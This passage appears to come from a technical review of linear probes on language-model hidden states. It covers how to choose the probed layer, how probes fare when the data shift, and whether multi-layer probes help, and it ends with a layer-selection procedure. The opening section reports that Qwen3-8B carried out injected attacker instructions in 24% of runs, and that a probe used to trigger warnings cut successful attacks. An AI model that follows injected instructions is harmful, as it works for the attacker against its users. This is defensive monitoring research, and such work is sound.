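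In Qwen3-8B, a probe could detect attacks almost perfectly from the hidden states, but the model still often followed them. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on unfamiliar attacks and tasks, while the model carried out the attacker's instructions in 24% of the runs that contained them. On 500 runs where specially adapted attacks had succeeded, the AUROC was 0.999.

Dong and colleagues used the probe to decide when to insert a warning at the start of the model's reasoning. In eight difficult settings, this reduced successful attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. The probe helped mainly by avoiding needless warnings, since inserting the warning every time worked about as well against attacks (3.6%), but the model then completed only 54% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69% when the probe decided.

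### Why the test score can't choose the layer

If researchers probe every layer and report the best test score, the score they report is partly due to luck. Suppose a model has 32 layers, the true accuracy is 80% at each of them, and the test set has 200 examples. A single score then has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the layers' errors were independent, the highest score would average about 86%. In practice, neighbouring layers tend to misclassify the same examples. With a correlation of 0.9 between the scores, the highest would average about 82%. That is still two points too high, which is more than most of the declines near the output measured so far.

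The solution is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its score on another. Dong and colleagues instead chose which layers to report by their scores on the final test data. They present these scores as the strongest signal in each model, not as the expected performance of a deployed probe, and recommend choosing the layer on a separate calibration set.

Scores on the training data can't replace scores on unfamiliar data when choosing a layer. At one token position near the start of Qwen3.5-9B's replies, the training AUROC averaged 0.98 across the layers, so almost any layer would have looked like a safe choice. On unfamiliar attacks and tasks, the average was 0.72 and the best layer reached 0.93.

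### The best layer moves

Dong and colleagues found these best layers for detecting injected instructions:

| Model | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7 of 24 | 0.29 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 of 78 | 0.49 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20 of 24 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 of 60 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92 of 93 | 0.99 |

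None of these peaks lies between depths of 0.5 and 0.7, the range where Odonnat and colleagues' probes on normalised states did best. A probe at 0.6 may still do well in models whose curves are nearly flat, but it would be risky for Qwen3.5-9B.

The best layer can also change with the texts. For Qwen3-8B, it was layer 19 on the training data and layer 34 on the unfamiliar data. This change probably matters little, because the average layer still had an AUROC of 0.95 on the unfamiliar data.

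A shift in the data did much more harm in Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*. They used seven embedding models to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing, using nine collections of texts in seven languages. The score measured agreement with human ratings and counted large errors more than small ones. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

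When the training and test texts came from the same mix of collections, agreement averaged 0.587 and the middle layers did best. When the test texts came from a collection that the probes hadn't seen, average agreement fell to 0.379. A simple model that used only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words scored 0.336, so the hidden states added little. There was also no longer a consistent best layer. On unseen collections, logistic regression on Qwen3-4B scored 0.497 at the best layer but averaged 0.381 across layers. Identifying the best layer would have required labels from the new collection.

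Some of this drop may come from the labels. The collections differ in how they assigned proficiency levels, and 775 of the 806 Italian texts belong to two neighbouring levels, which makes high agreement harder to achieve. Still, a monitor could face similar differences after deployment.

### Do probes on several layers work better?

A probe that reads several layers could remove the need to choose one, and it can pick up information that is hard to read from any single layer. For example, it can subtract noise that two layers share, just as a probe on one layer can cancel noise shared by two coordinates.

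Merzouk and colleagues found that a linear probe on all layers of Qwen3-4B together predicted the remaining length of an answer with lower error than any single-layer probe. The error of the single-layer probes fell through the middle of the network and then levelled off at around 80 tokens. This result comes from one model and one set of maths problems, and the target was a number rather than a class. The combined probe also had 37 times as many inputs as a single-layer probe, which can be a disadvantage when examples are scarce or the data shift. Dong and colleagues found that joining three neighbouring layers of Qwen3-8B slightly lowered the average AUROC on unfamiliar data, from 0.964 to 0.956.

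Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, combined tokens as well as layers. Their probes first summarise the tokens within each layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then combine the layer summaries. The simplest version takes a fixed average or maximum. Another learns a weight for each token and layer, and the largest uses self-attention, with about 35 million trainable parameters. They compare these with SentriLlama, an earlier method that trains a classifier on one selected layer of the same model:

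| Probe | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | Emotion | ToxicChat | ToxicChat, trained on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One selected layer (SentriLlama) | 95.8 | 95.9 | 82.2 | | |
| All layers, fixed summary | 94.1 | 92.3 | 69.2 | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| All layers, learned weights | 95.1 | 94.4 | 84.6 | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| All layers, self-attention | 95.2 | 95.4 | 87.7 | 84.5 | 72.9 |

The first three columns give accuracy in per cent. The ToxicChat columns give F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed toxic prompts and false alarms.

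The single layer was slightly better on film reviews, while the largest probe was 5.5 points better on emotions. The methods also read the tokens differently, so this gap may not come from the extra layers. Probes that used every layer still scored 12 to 20 points lower on ToxicChat when trained on another safety dataset.

Meyoyan and Del Corro found that the learned weights were spread over many layers, and argue that the evidence of toxicity is spread out too. But the formula for the weights nearly guarantees a spread, because it limits each layer's score to between −1 and 1 before the softmax turns the scores into weights. With 29 layer summaries, no layer can receive more than *e* ÷ (*e* + 28/*e*), or about 21% of the total weight, even if it contains all the useful information.

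Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, report much larger gains. Their method averages the tokens in each layer, then uses a small neural network to exchange information between the layers before classifying the text. Averaging their results over four models and five classification tasks gives:

| Method | Mean accuracy |
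|---|---|
| Last layer, simple classifier | 55.2% |
| Learned weighted sum of all layers | 56.0% |
| Best single layer, simple classifier | 62.7% |
| Last layer, neural network | 79.8% |
| All layers, network that exchanges information | 87.9% |

The method's 25-point lead over the best single layer overstates what the other layers add, because a neural network reading only the last layer accounts for 17 of those points. The remaining 8 points are a fairer estimate, though the two networks also differ in design. The simple classifiers also look unusually weak. On the Emotion dataset, the best layer of Llama3-8B scored 38%, while SentriLlama scored 82% with one layer of a smaller Llama model.

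The weighted sum of layers did worse than the best single layer in all 20 combinations of model and task. Training could have put nearly all the weight on that layer, so the gap must come from how the weights were learned or from how the study chose the best layer.

Multi-layer probes therefore seem most promising for labels with several classes and plenty of training data, but a well-chosen single layer is often nearly as good. Multi-layer probes also add processing time. In Meyoyan and Del Corro's tests, processing a prompt took 26 milliseconds without a probe, 31 with a probe that used learned weights, and 40 with one that used self-attention. When a separate 8-billion-parameter safety model ran first, the total was 123 milliseconds.

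### A procedure for choosing the layer

1. **Choose the token position to suit the purpose.** To predict the model's next action, use the hidden state just before it acts.
2. **Divide the labelled data by source.** Keep whole datasets, tasks or types of attack out of the training set. Use some of them to choose the layer and save others for the final test.
3. **Train a regularised linear probe at every layer.** Choose the layer that does best across the validation sources. If several neighbouring layers are about equally good, take one from the middle of the group, since a lone peak is more likely to be luck.
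4. **Compare it with simple alternatives.** These should include a probe at a relative depth of about 0.6 and a classifier that uses only surface features such as text length. If there is too little data to validate a layer, the fixed depth is a reasonable default.
5. **Try combining layers.** Keep the larger probe only if it also does better on the unfamiliar validation sources and is worth the extra time.
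6. **Run the final test once, on sources that played no part in any earlier choice.** Repeat the whole procedure when the model changes, and check the probe again on new labelled examples when the texts change.
7. **Before claiming that the model uses the label, intervene.** Remove the probe's directions at several layers, copy in hidden states from other runs, and compare the effects with random changes of the same size.
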